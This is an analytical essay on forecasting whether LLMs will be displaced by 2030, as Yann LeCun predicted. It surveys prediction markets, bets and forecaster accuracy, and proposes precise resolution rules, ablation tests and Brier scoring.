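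Two other Manifold markets help to separate the causes. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has a much clearer rule. A recognisable transformer with modifications counts as yes, and so does a result too close to call. The answer is no only if the new design differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. That market stood at 97% in mid-December 2025, so traders using play money can still be near certain. But it had only about two weeks left to run, which made it easy to be confident about the outcome.

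Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* also defines "transformer-like" in detail, and it stood at just 63%, with ten traders. It runs a year longer than the wager, but if 98% was right for January 2027, one more year hardly explains such a low figure. I can't divide the gap exactly, but the wording probably explains about a third of it and traders' inattention most of the rest.

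Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) opened in July 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, and concerned language modelling in December 2025. In its last weeks, 66 forecasters put the chance at 94%. The evidence favours yes, since Fichtl and colleagues found no model with a known alternative architecture in the top ten of Chatbot Arena in October 2025. A forecast made so close to the deadline shows little foresight. The outcome is more interesting, because a yes means that transformers stayed state of the art for more than five years after the question opened.

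### Carlini's readers

In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini asked people, mostly readers of his website, for the odds that the best AI system would still be a slightly modified transformer-based LLM in 2027 and in 2030. They were almost certain that it would be in 2027, but Carlini (2025) found them "highly confident" that it would not be in 2030. He remarked that three years was not long for such a reversal, though transformers themselves were only a few years old.

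He published the distributions of the answers but no average. Round numbers can still illustrate how abrupt a change the respondents expected. Suppose a typical respondent gave 95% for January 2027 and 30% for January 2030. The first figure implies a risk of replacement of about 2.4% a year, and the second requires that risk to jump to about 32% a year between 2027 and 2030. To justify the jump, respondents would need to expect some event around 2027, and not just feel that 2030 is far away. Carlini's rule for what counts as a new architecture is stricter than Frankle and Rush's.

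The copy of the question in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* has stood at 80% for 2027 and 52% for 2030, which implies a risk of about 13% a year between those dates that we stop using them. Only four people have traded on it, so these prices are weak evidence.

| Proposition | Deadline | Odds of yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
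| Frankle–Rush wager (Manifold) | 1 January 2027 | 56% (August 2025), 64% (April 2026) | 126, then 129 |
| Transformers lead most language benchmarks (Metaculus) | 1 January 2027 | 72% (October 2024), 98% (October 2025) | 13, then 19 |
| Transformer-derived designs lead language modelling (Metaculus) | December 2025 | 94% (November 2025) | 66 |
| Leading language model is a recognisable transformer (Manifold) | Start of 2026 | 97% (December 2025) | 70 |
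| Best public multimodal model is transformer-like (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 63% | 10 |
| Best AI system is a slightly modified LLM of 2024 (Manifold) | 1 January 2027 and 2030 | 80% and 52% | 4 |

These forecasts are all about transformers, so none tests LeCun's prediction directly. Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer was lower, at 44% in February 2026, but it has no fixed date and can stay open until 2049.

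### LeCun's dates

LeCun made a five-year prediction about LLMs twenty months before Davos, in a talk at Northeastern University in late May 2023. bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), notes by someone who followed the talk, records the prediction that "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them". The university's own report, Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, confirms the event and his general view but does not mention the five years. The notes are believable because the prediction resembles what he said at Davos.

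In the same notes, LeCun listed three challenges for AI "over the next decade or so": learning to predict the world, to reason, and to plan complex actions. So he expected LLMs to be gone in five years, while the main abilities he wanted in their successors might take ten. Both forecasts can be right only if a successor can replace LLMs before it has all of those abilities.

| When he spoke | What he predicted | When it falls due |
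|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nobody sensible will use auto-regressive LLMs in five years | May 2028 |
| January 2025 | The current paradigm has three to five years left | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| April 2026 | At the very best, AI will be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years | April 2031 |
| May 2026 | The industry will recognise the change of paradigm | Early 2027 |

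The April 2026 remark, from his lecture at Brown University, is about human-level intelligence and sets no date for the end of LLMs. The last prediction comes from the published description of a podcast, Effron (2026), *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*. It is the shortest of the four and the easiest to declare a success, because it concerns what the industry thinks. Someone could cite the billion dollars investors gave AMI Labs as recognition, though others could point to the far larger sums still going into LLMs.

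Between May 2023 and January 2025, the latest date by which LLMs should be obsolete moved twenty months later, as much time as had passed. If a forecaster says "within five years" every two years and always counts from the latest statement, the deadline is 2028 in 2023, 2030 in 2025, and 2032 in 2027. Nothing can prove such a forecast wrong, because its current deadline is always in the future.

That would be an unfair description of LeCun's record so far. None of his deadlines for LLMs has passed, and the January 2025 range begins before May 2028, so he may have been repeating the same prediction with a wider margin. Each statement should be judged by its own date. The Northeastern prediction, which lacks the clause about a central component, has the earliest deadline and is harder to meet.

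A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that LLMs will be replaced in about five years. That answer would be right every time if LLMs always had a 50% chance of being replaced in the next five years, however long they had already lasted. But their survival would still be evidence against that assumption, which gives them only a 25% chance of lasting ten years from the first forecast and a 6% chance of lasting twenty. LeCun gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how much each passing year should count against his forecast.

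### What he said they could not do

LeCun's claims about particular abilities are easier to check. He made the best-known one in January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 was correctly answering questions about this example in 2023. He could reply that the example had become famous by then. That is a fair point about one question, but it does little to defend a claim as strong as "never" and "GPT-5000". The failed prediction does not settle his broader argument about text, since a model can know that objects move with tables and still be poor at predicting how they move.

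At Northeastern in 2023, LeCun said that LLMs were not good at reasoning, planning or arithmetic, and that the current architecture could not fix this. He was wrong about arithmetic within a little over two years. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 managed more than 2,000 successive additions in one go while still writing one token after another. Results from reasoning models have also contradicted him on mathematics. However, according to the notes on his talk, putting a planner or a chain of thought on top of an LLM could solve the problem. If that was LeCun's view and not the note-taker's comment, his prediction was only about models that answer without working anything out first. Other LLMs have indeed overtaken models of that kind.

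He was more accurate about reliability. He said in 2023 that auto-regressive LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic", and PPC Land reported that he used almost the same words at New York University in September 2025. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on the ability that includes not inventing facts. He also called LLMs gullible because a user could persuade them that 2 + 2 = 5, and Chang later found that more capable GPT-5 models were more likely to give in to users. But "cannot be made factual" needs an error rate before anyone can score it, because read strictly, a single invented footnote would confirm it, and people would fail the same standard.

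LeCun also told his audience at Northeastern that human feedback from a few thousand paid raters could never correct a system meant to hold all human knowledge, and that it would take millions of vetted volunteers, as at Wikipedia. Developers now use programs to do much of the checking in mathematics and programming. No comparable solution exists for obituaries or medical advice, so he may still be right there. According to the notes, he also predicted that LLMs would be useful for generating code and that software engineering would be revolutionised. He deserves credit for that prediction, which his critics seldom quote.

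### Marcus against Brundage

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he had advised on its readiness for AGI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, but he may have been less confident than that, since people also make public bets to draw attention to a question.

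Some of the tasks are close to things models already do. They include turning proofs in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Others are following the plot of a new film or novel and writing short biographies without obvious errors.

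The remaining three are a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and a paradigm-shifting discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. The bet is much harder for Brundage than "eight out of ten" sounds, because AI has to manage at least one of these three even if it does the other seven.

The bet has just under thirteen months left. GPT-6 Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence on the first task, though the bet asks for arbitrary proofs. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, although those puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games. The Navier–Stokes proof itself is the obvious candidate for the discovery, but the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof shifts a scientific paradigm and how much the people at OpenAI contributed. Marcus probably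 still has the better side of the bet, mostly because of the demand for reliability and the three prizes. If Brundage wins, that would not refute LeCun's claim about displacement, since the bet allows any kind of AI system.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2027

FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that a world model from AMI Labs will beat the leading LLMs before 2028. The forecast requires AMI Labs to release the model and compare it with leading LLMs, not just with other world models, on a test that is widely recognised or independently verified. A win by a Google DeepMind or World Labs model wouldn't count.

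FutureSearch also forecasts when AMI Labs will first release a public product, model or API. The median is March 2028, with only about two-fifths of the probability in 2027. If a win requires a release, an overall probability of 21% implies that AMI Labs has a roughly even chance of beating LLMs at something, provided it releases anything in time. That is fairly generous for a forecaster who admits to believing in LLMs and not in LeCun's approach. Most of the 21% comes from tests of video planning, physical reasoning and predicting the results of movement, where LLMs are weak. A win there would support LeCun's research, but a company could hold that record for years while people kept using LLMs for everything else.

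*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a LessWrong post by a programmer, predicts that by 2027 people will broadly acknowledge that LLMs are "plateauing" and will be discussing what must replace them. The writer also expects LLMs to still make basic mistakes that a five-year-old would never make, even as the media praise their results in mathematics olympiads. They will have taken few jobs outside a few specific fields, the writer predicts, and will improve the writer's own productivity by less than 25%.

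The prediction of a plateau looks poor at the end of 2026, given METR's latest update and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The prediction about basic mistakes looks much stronger, and it doesn't depend on a plateau, because a model can improve quickly at long tasks and still misunderstand a simple request. The productivity figure is a personal estimate, and the post dismisses contrary reports in advance by saying that people who think AI helps more are mostly mistaken.

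### How accurate the forecasters have been

Carlini's survey showed that respondents were overconfident before the answers were known. He asked them for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the best AI system's placing among the participants in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, although anyone could have been safe by answering "between 0 and 100%". Some respondents set their upper limit below the median human, a level that Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 had probably passed already. He saw the same overconfidence on all the questions, among both enthusiasts and sceptics.

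Forecasters who follow AI closely have lately tended to underestimate its progress. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizons was out of date by March. She had also predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes how that prediction appeared to have failed by August, though the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

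*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of fast AI progress, is a scenario published in April 2025 that described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, something the scenario expected after two years would take between 2.2 and 2.9 years. If LLMs are displaced in 2031, a forecast that got the date badly wrong could still have been nearly right about the speed of progress.

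Epoch AI reviewed how well several hundred forecasters predicted AI developments in 2025. Their forecasts were reasonably close on benchmark scores but much too low on revenue. By the survey's figures, the leading AI companies' annualised revenue rose from about $4.5 billion to $30.5 billion, and even an experienced forecaster who expected it to more than triple was far off. The starting figure may have been too low, but with another estimate of $6.4 billion, revenue would still have grown almost fivefold.

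Benchmark scores are probably easier to forecast because they tend to follow a trend, and extending that trend often gives a good forecast. The displacement of LLMs would break the trend, so this method would miss it. The forecasters' good results for 2025 therefore give little reason to trust them about 2030. Their revenue error is more relevant to LeCun's prediction because it concerns how much people use LLMs, and they underestimated revenue from the technology he expected people to abandon.

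## How to turn such a prediction into a fair test

Neither the bets and forecasts on record nor LeCun's own loose wording can settle whether his Davos prediction came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests imagining that you ask a clairvoyant your question. If someone who sees the whole future could not give a definite answer, the question is badly written. LeCun's prediction fails this test because a clairvoyant who could see all of 2030 would still have to ask him what he meant by "in their right mind" and "central component".

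Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend splitting such a question into several precise ones. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, for example, a forecaster can ask whether it will lose first place in the rankings of national income. LeCun's prediction and his claim about human-level AI can be split into four questions, all due on 23 January 2030, five years after he spoke:

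1. Is the most capable AI model an LLM?
2. Is an LLM the central component of the most used AI systems?
3. Has the use of LLMs fallen?
4. Does any system meet a named definition of AGI, and if so, what kind of system is it?

Wording a prediction carefully helps prevent later disputes about whether it came true. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" selling something meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. Even professional question writers have trouble with this. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that about 8% of Metaculus questions end without a valid answer. When an expert checked 100 of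 the researchers' own computer-generated questions, three had no valid answer, all because the data source was unavailable.

### Rules for all four questions

The rules must first define an LLM. Existing markets differ on hybrids, which mix transformer and state-space layers. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which stood at 16%, a hybrid does not count as a loss for transformers, but in another Manifold market it could count as a new architecture. The type of layer should not matter for LeCun's prediction, so hybrids and text diffusion models both count as LLMs.

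Leading models are also trained on images and video, so the definition of an LLM needs a numerical threshold. A model could count as an LLM if at least a quarter of its pretraining computation went to predicting text, as another kind of model if less than a twentieth did, and as mixed if the share fell in between. A network that started from an LLM's weights would still count as an LLM, however much robot video it was later trained on. These thresholds are arbitrary, but both sides can agree to them today, before knowing which side they will favour.

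Three judges could apply the rules and decide by majority vote. LeCun, or someone who shares his view, would choose one, a defender of scaling would choose another, and those two judges would choose the third. They would need their own budget, because some of the checks below would take weeks and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. They would also need a statement of purpose, because *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* recommends letting a question's intent guide the answer when the wording is ambiguous. Here the purpose is to find out whether another kind of AI has taken over the work that LLMs do now.

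Secrecy is a harder problem. LeCun complained at Davos that some laboratories had "clammed up", according to the World Economic Forum transcript, and they have not become more open since. Manifold's market on the best multimodal model of 2027 cannot resolve until someone discloses the architecture, which may never happen. The judges could instead ask each developer, in confidence, what share of its pretraining went into predicting text, and have an auditor confirm the answer. This would reveal much less than the design of the model's layers. If a developer refused, the judges would have to rely on technical reports and public statements, and they would classify the model only if two judges were at least 90% sure. They would record any question still open on 23 January 2031 as "undetermined".

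### Which kind of model leads

The first question covers models that the public can use on the day. No single benchmark is likely to last until then. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models all score too close to the top for the test to separate them. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model to give a rough estimate of how much information this loses. In that model, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test determines a system's general ability to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4.

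Those points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best available source for this question. The index combines dozens of benchmarks. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch AI can work out how hard each test is relative to the others and place old and new models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles how examiners compare candidates who took different exams. New benchmarks can replace ones that are no longer useful, and scores remain comparable.

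Asking which model leads is also safer than asking whether a model will pass a fixed score, because a threshold that looks demanding when it is set can become nearly useless within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

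The top-ranked model changes often, and models sometimes tie for first. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together at the top. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 174 points, ahead of Astra's 169. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that now lets the index estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being better than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being better than Fable 5.1.

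The rule could use these probabilities to define a leading group, consisting of the top model and every model with at least a 10% chance of being better than it. The answer would be yes if every model in the group is an LLM, no if none is, and "undetermined" if the group includes both kinds or a mixed model. By this rule, Astra and Opus 5.5 would count as tied, but the tie would not affect the answer because both are LLMs.

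The judges should use the overall score, since the leader can differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record 170 points for Astra in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164. It also gives Astra an overall score of 166, three points below the November figure for the same model, so the judges should compare scores only within one version of the index and save a copy on the day. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, they can run its public code themselves.

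Benchmarks can also unfairly favor LLMs. *General capability*, a forum essay, points out that existing models strongly influence which benchmarks get made. Test writers choose tasks that LLMs can at least attempt, and a world model that cannot read the question would get no score. FutureSearch expects that if AMI Labs is right about LLMs, the first sign will be something the standard metrics don't measure.

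LeCun's side should therefore have a second way to win. The judges could commission 200 new tasks and keep them secret, with 50 each from office work, programming, video prediction and robot control. Every system would get the same budget per task. If another kind of model beat the best LLM on more than half of the 200, the answer to the first question would be no, whatever the index showed. A model that was better only at video prediction and robot control could win at most 100 tasks, so it would also have to beat the best LLM at some office work or programming, which LLMs are used for. Outsiders should check the tasks beforehand, because only one of the eight benchmarks in Epoch AI's October reviews passed. Three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

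Examiners can also get some information from tests that models already pass easily. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the way a model solves an easy problem gives clues to how it will do on harder ones. But the methods for reading those clues failed under some changes in conditions, and they would be of little use for comparing an LLM with a system that does not write out its reasoning.

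### Taking out the language model

The second question is the closest to what LeCun said. It concerns the five AI products with the most weekly users, by their makers' published figures. A product should count only if people can give it many different kinds of task. Otherwise recommendation feeds and route planners might fill the list, and LeCun's prediction would already have been true when he made it.

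To decide what is central to a product, the judges could take out the language model and measure how much worse the product gets. Simply deleting it would show too little. A robot that cannot understand a request does nothing, but a robot without a battery does nothing either, and nobody would call the battery the central component of its intelligence. So the judges should replace each part with a stand-in that does the routine part of its job. If an LLM only passes on requests, for instance, a menu of goals can stand in for it. The loss is then

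loss = (F − R) / F

where F is the share of tasks the full system completes and R is the share it completes with the stand-in.

The LLM is central if its loss is at least 50% and exceeds every other part's loss by at least 20 percentage points. It is not central if any other part's loss exceeds the LLM's by at least 20 points. Any other result is inconclusive. The figures in this table are invented to show how the test works.

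| System | Part replaced | Stand-in | Tasks completed out of 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | None | | 80 | |
| | LLM | Menu of goals | 68 | 15% |
| | World model | Fixed movement routines | 16 | 80% |
| Robot B | None | | 80 | |
| | LLM | Menu of goals | 12 | 85% |
| | World model | Fixed movement routines | 60 | 25% |
| Coding agent | None | | 70 | |
| | LLM | Program that tries standard edits | 3 | 96% |
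| | Test runner | No test results | 49 | 30% |
| | Saved notes | No notes | 63 | 10% |

Both robots contain an LLM and a world model and might seem identical to a customer, but LeCun's prediction fits only robot A. In robot A, the LLM turns "clear the table" into a goal, and the world model works out everything else. A person choosing "clear the table" from a menu could do the LLM's job almost as well. In robot B, the LLM plans the steps, which are to scrape the plates, stack them and leave the wine glasses until last. The world model is used only to work out how to grip each object. If a menu replaced the LLM in robot B, nothing in the robot could break the job into steps.

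The coding agent is an easy case. Its LLM reads the bug report, finds the fault and writes the repair, and the agent can still fix most bugs without running tests. By 2030, however, a coding agent might also contain a world model that predicts what a program will do. Suppose this agent completes 90 tasks when intact, 20 when a stand-in replaces the LLM, and 27 when a stand-in replaces the world model. The loss is 78% without the LLM and 70% without the world model, which is too small a difference to decide which one is central. LeCun spoke of "the central component" as if every system had exactly one, but some may have two.

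Any part of a system looks indispensable if its replacement is weak. Each side should therefore get the same time and money to build replacements, and the judges should use whichever works best. A replacement for an LLM must not contain an LLM or have been trained on one's output. The judges should also remove all the LLMs at once, since many products use several and one can often do another's job. They also need enough tasks, because with only 100, chance alone can easily move an 80% success rate by eight points in either direction.

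The answer to the second question is yes if an LLM is central in at least three of the five products, no if at least three products are found not to have a central LLM, and undetermined otherwise. Each company would have to run the test on its own product with an auditor watching. If a company refused, the judges could test the most similar open system, provided they had good evidence that the designs matched. Without that evidence, the product would count as undetermined. The scheme's weakest point is its reliance on companies' cooperation, since two or three refusals could prevent a clear answer.

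### Whether people have stopped using them

For the third question, "fallen" could mean that use has dropped by at least half from its level at the end of 2026. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, so the threshold would be 600 million. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) covered a similar announcement in July, but "active" can mean daily or monthly, depending on who is counting, so the rule has to specify weekly users.

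OpenAI could stop publishing the figure, or people could move to a rival's LLM, so the judges need a second source that covers more than one company. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Half of the August share is 9.5%. The figures come from a poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, whose results Epoch AI tracks in *Polling on AI usage*. If that series ends, the Pew Research Center's surveys could replace it. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew's latest finding that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

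The answer is yes if both measures are below half of their 2026 levels, no if both are above half, and undetermined if one is above and the other below. This threshold is generous to LeCun, because his phrase "nobody in their right mind", taken literally, would require a fall to nearly zero.

Both measures have a flaw that would help his critics, because they could count other kinds of AI as LLMs. By 2030 someone who tells a pollster that they use AI every day might be using a world model, and ChatGPT itself might no longer depend on an LLM. The pollsters would need to ask which products people use, and the judges would count only those that the removal test showed to have an LLM at the centre. LLM use could also collapse because of a new law or a steep rise in prices. If the use of all AI fell by as much, nothing would have displaced LLMs, and the judges should record that alongside the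 answer.

### Whether anything counts as AGI

The fourth question needs a definition of AGI that someone will still be applying in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition for its panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. A commercially available system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. For this forecast, AGI exists once more than half of the panel agrees that a system has met both conditions.

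If the panel agrees, the judges would use the removal test to classify the system as an LLM with ordinary tools such as a web browser, a combination of an LLM and another central part, or a system in which no LLM is central. The judges would answer "undetermined" if the panel did not vote or if the judges could not classify the system. Most likely, no such system will exist by LeCun's 2030 deadline. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, by this definition, will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, nine years after the deadline.

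Relying on a panel's vote has a cost, because a forecast of the vote differs from a forecast of the event. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example from an earlier question to the same panel. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid AI progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it does not. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then

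0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

The institute's report originally presented the experts' answers about the panel's votes as their own beliefs about progress. The institute corrected this after titotal and another reader complained. titotal recommends asking forecasters both what they believe will happen and what they believe the panel will decide, though only their answers about the panel can be scored objectively.

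LeCun might reject this definition because it leaves out physical work. That objection is reasonable now, but it would look like an excuse if he first raised it in 2030, after an LLM had met the definition. He and his critics should agree on a definition in advance, even if they have to add a physical task such as loading a dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen.

### What a deadline can settle

The claim that LLMs will be displaced by 23 January 2030 can be checked on that date. The second question should decide whether LeCun's prediction came true, because he was predicting what people would use and what would be central to it. The first and third questions show in what way he was right or wrong. If the best model is no longer an LLM but the most used products still depend on one, he will have been right about the research but too early in predicting that everyone else would move away from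 LLMs.

A deadline is much less useful for testing the claim that LLMs will never reach general intelligence. A single LLM that met the agreed definition would refute the claim, but no deadline can confirm it. The claim would remain unresolved if no AGI existed in January 2030, or if another kind of system reached general intelligence first. Repeated failures by larger and better-trained LLMs would make the claim more plausible, but defenders of scaling could always argue for trying one more model.

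A missed deadline doesn't show that LLMs will never be displaced. If a world model replaces them in 2031, LeCun will have been wrong about the date but right to expect a new paradigm, so the judges should keep asking the questions for some years after 2030. His condition that his group's plan succeed on schedule applied only to the new systems, so the judges can fairly ignore it when scoring whether LLMs became obsolete. They can note separately whether AMI Labs had produced a working system by then.

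The judges could hold a rehearsal on 23 January 2028, the earliest date in his range, to find out which companies cooperate and which rules don't work. A result in favour of LLMs then could not refute him, because he gave himself until 2030.

### Signs to write down beforehand

Forecasters should look for evidence before 2030. Four developments would make displacement more likely, and forecasters can define them now, before they are tempted to reinterpret the news. For each one, they should write down how likely it is to happen by January 2029 if displacement is on the way, and how likely if it is not.

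In one fair test, an independent group would train an LLM and a rival system with the same amount of compute, at two sizes at least ten times apart, and compare them on tasks that both can do. If the rival won at both sizes, and by more at the larger one, it would deserve to be taken very seriously. This test is fairer to a new approach than a comparison with products that have had billions of dollars spent on them.

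Another sign would be a victory over the leading LLMs on a widely recognised benchmark. FutureSearch's 21% forecast for AMI Labs already covers a version of this, but a fair sign should count wins by any developer and require that both sides have the same task and information. A world model's win over an LLM at predicting a robot's next camera image shows very little if the LLM had no access to the camera feed.

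Slowing progress in LLMs would give their developers a reason to try other approaches. The sign could be a year in which the best score on Epoch AI's index rises less than half as fast as it has since 2024. There is no hint of such a slowdown yet, since Bogaart and colleagues found Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend. The sign would also be ambiguous, because a shortage of chips could slow LLMs without favouring any rival, and tests that have become too easy can make progress look slower than it is. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

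The strongest of the four would be a leading laboratory replacing its main model with something that is not an LLM. The change should count only once customers can use the new model. An announcement should not be enough, because Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asks whether a big institution will do what it has just announced within three months, the answer is almost always no. They also found it hard to verify that something obscure had not happened. A laboratory could make this change without telling anyone, so the judges should ask the laboratories their confidential question about training every January.

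### Scoring the forecasts

Carlini complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to say things like "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute. He instead asks them to assign probabilities to precise claims, and he promised to email respondents their answers every January from 2026 to 2030. LeCun could still assign a probability to his prediction.

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The score can be used to compare two people's forecasts of whether LLMs will have lost their central place by January 2030.

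| Forecast of displacement | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, whereas Bosse and colleagues measured an average of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro on about 1,500 questions about current affairs. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. A person who believes that displacement has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 by saying 60%, and 0.33 by exaggerating to 90%. If the judges answer "undetermined", nobody gets a score, so forecasters should give the probability that displacement happened, assuming the judges can determine whether it did.

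A single result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. Someone who says 70% will beat someone who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in squared error, while chance moves the difference on any one question by about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 independent questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error. LeCun's four questions are closely linked, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. In 2030, it will be fair to judge whether his prediction came true, but the result will be much weaker evidence about his judgement in general.

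The signs are useful sooner, because they tell forecasters how far to change their minds. Suppose someone starts with a 25% chance of displacement by January 2030, the figure that the age rule gave for a comparable invention. She watches for a leading laboratory to change its main model by January 2029. If displacement is coming, she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that no laboratory will have switched by then, since companies may move late. If it isn't coming, she puts the chance of no switch at 0.98. January 2029 arrives and no laboratory has switched:

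(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.98) = 0.125 / 0.86 ≈ 15%

So she should lower her forecast from 25% to about 15%. If a laboratory had switched, the same calculation would have given

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.125 / 0.14 ≈ 89%

She would become much more confident that LeCun was right if the sign appeared, because she could hardly explain it otherwise. Its absence lowers her confidence only a little, because she half expected not to see it even if he was right.

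If a second sign with the same probabilities also failed to appear, she could repeat the calculation and lower her estimate to about 8%, but only if the two signs were independent. These are not, because a laboratory is unlikely to change its main model before a rival design has beaten LLMs at something. Once she knows that no rival has done so, she learns very little more from the absence of a switch.
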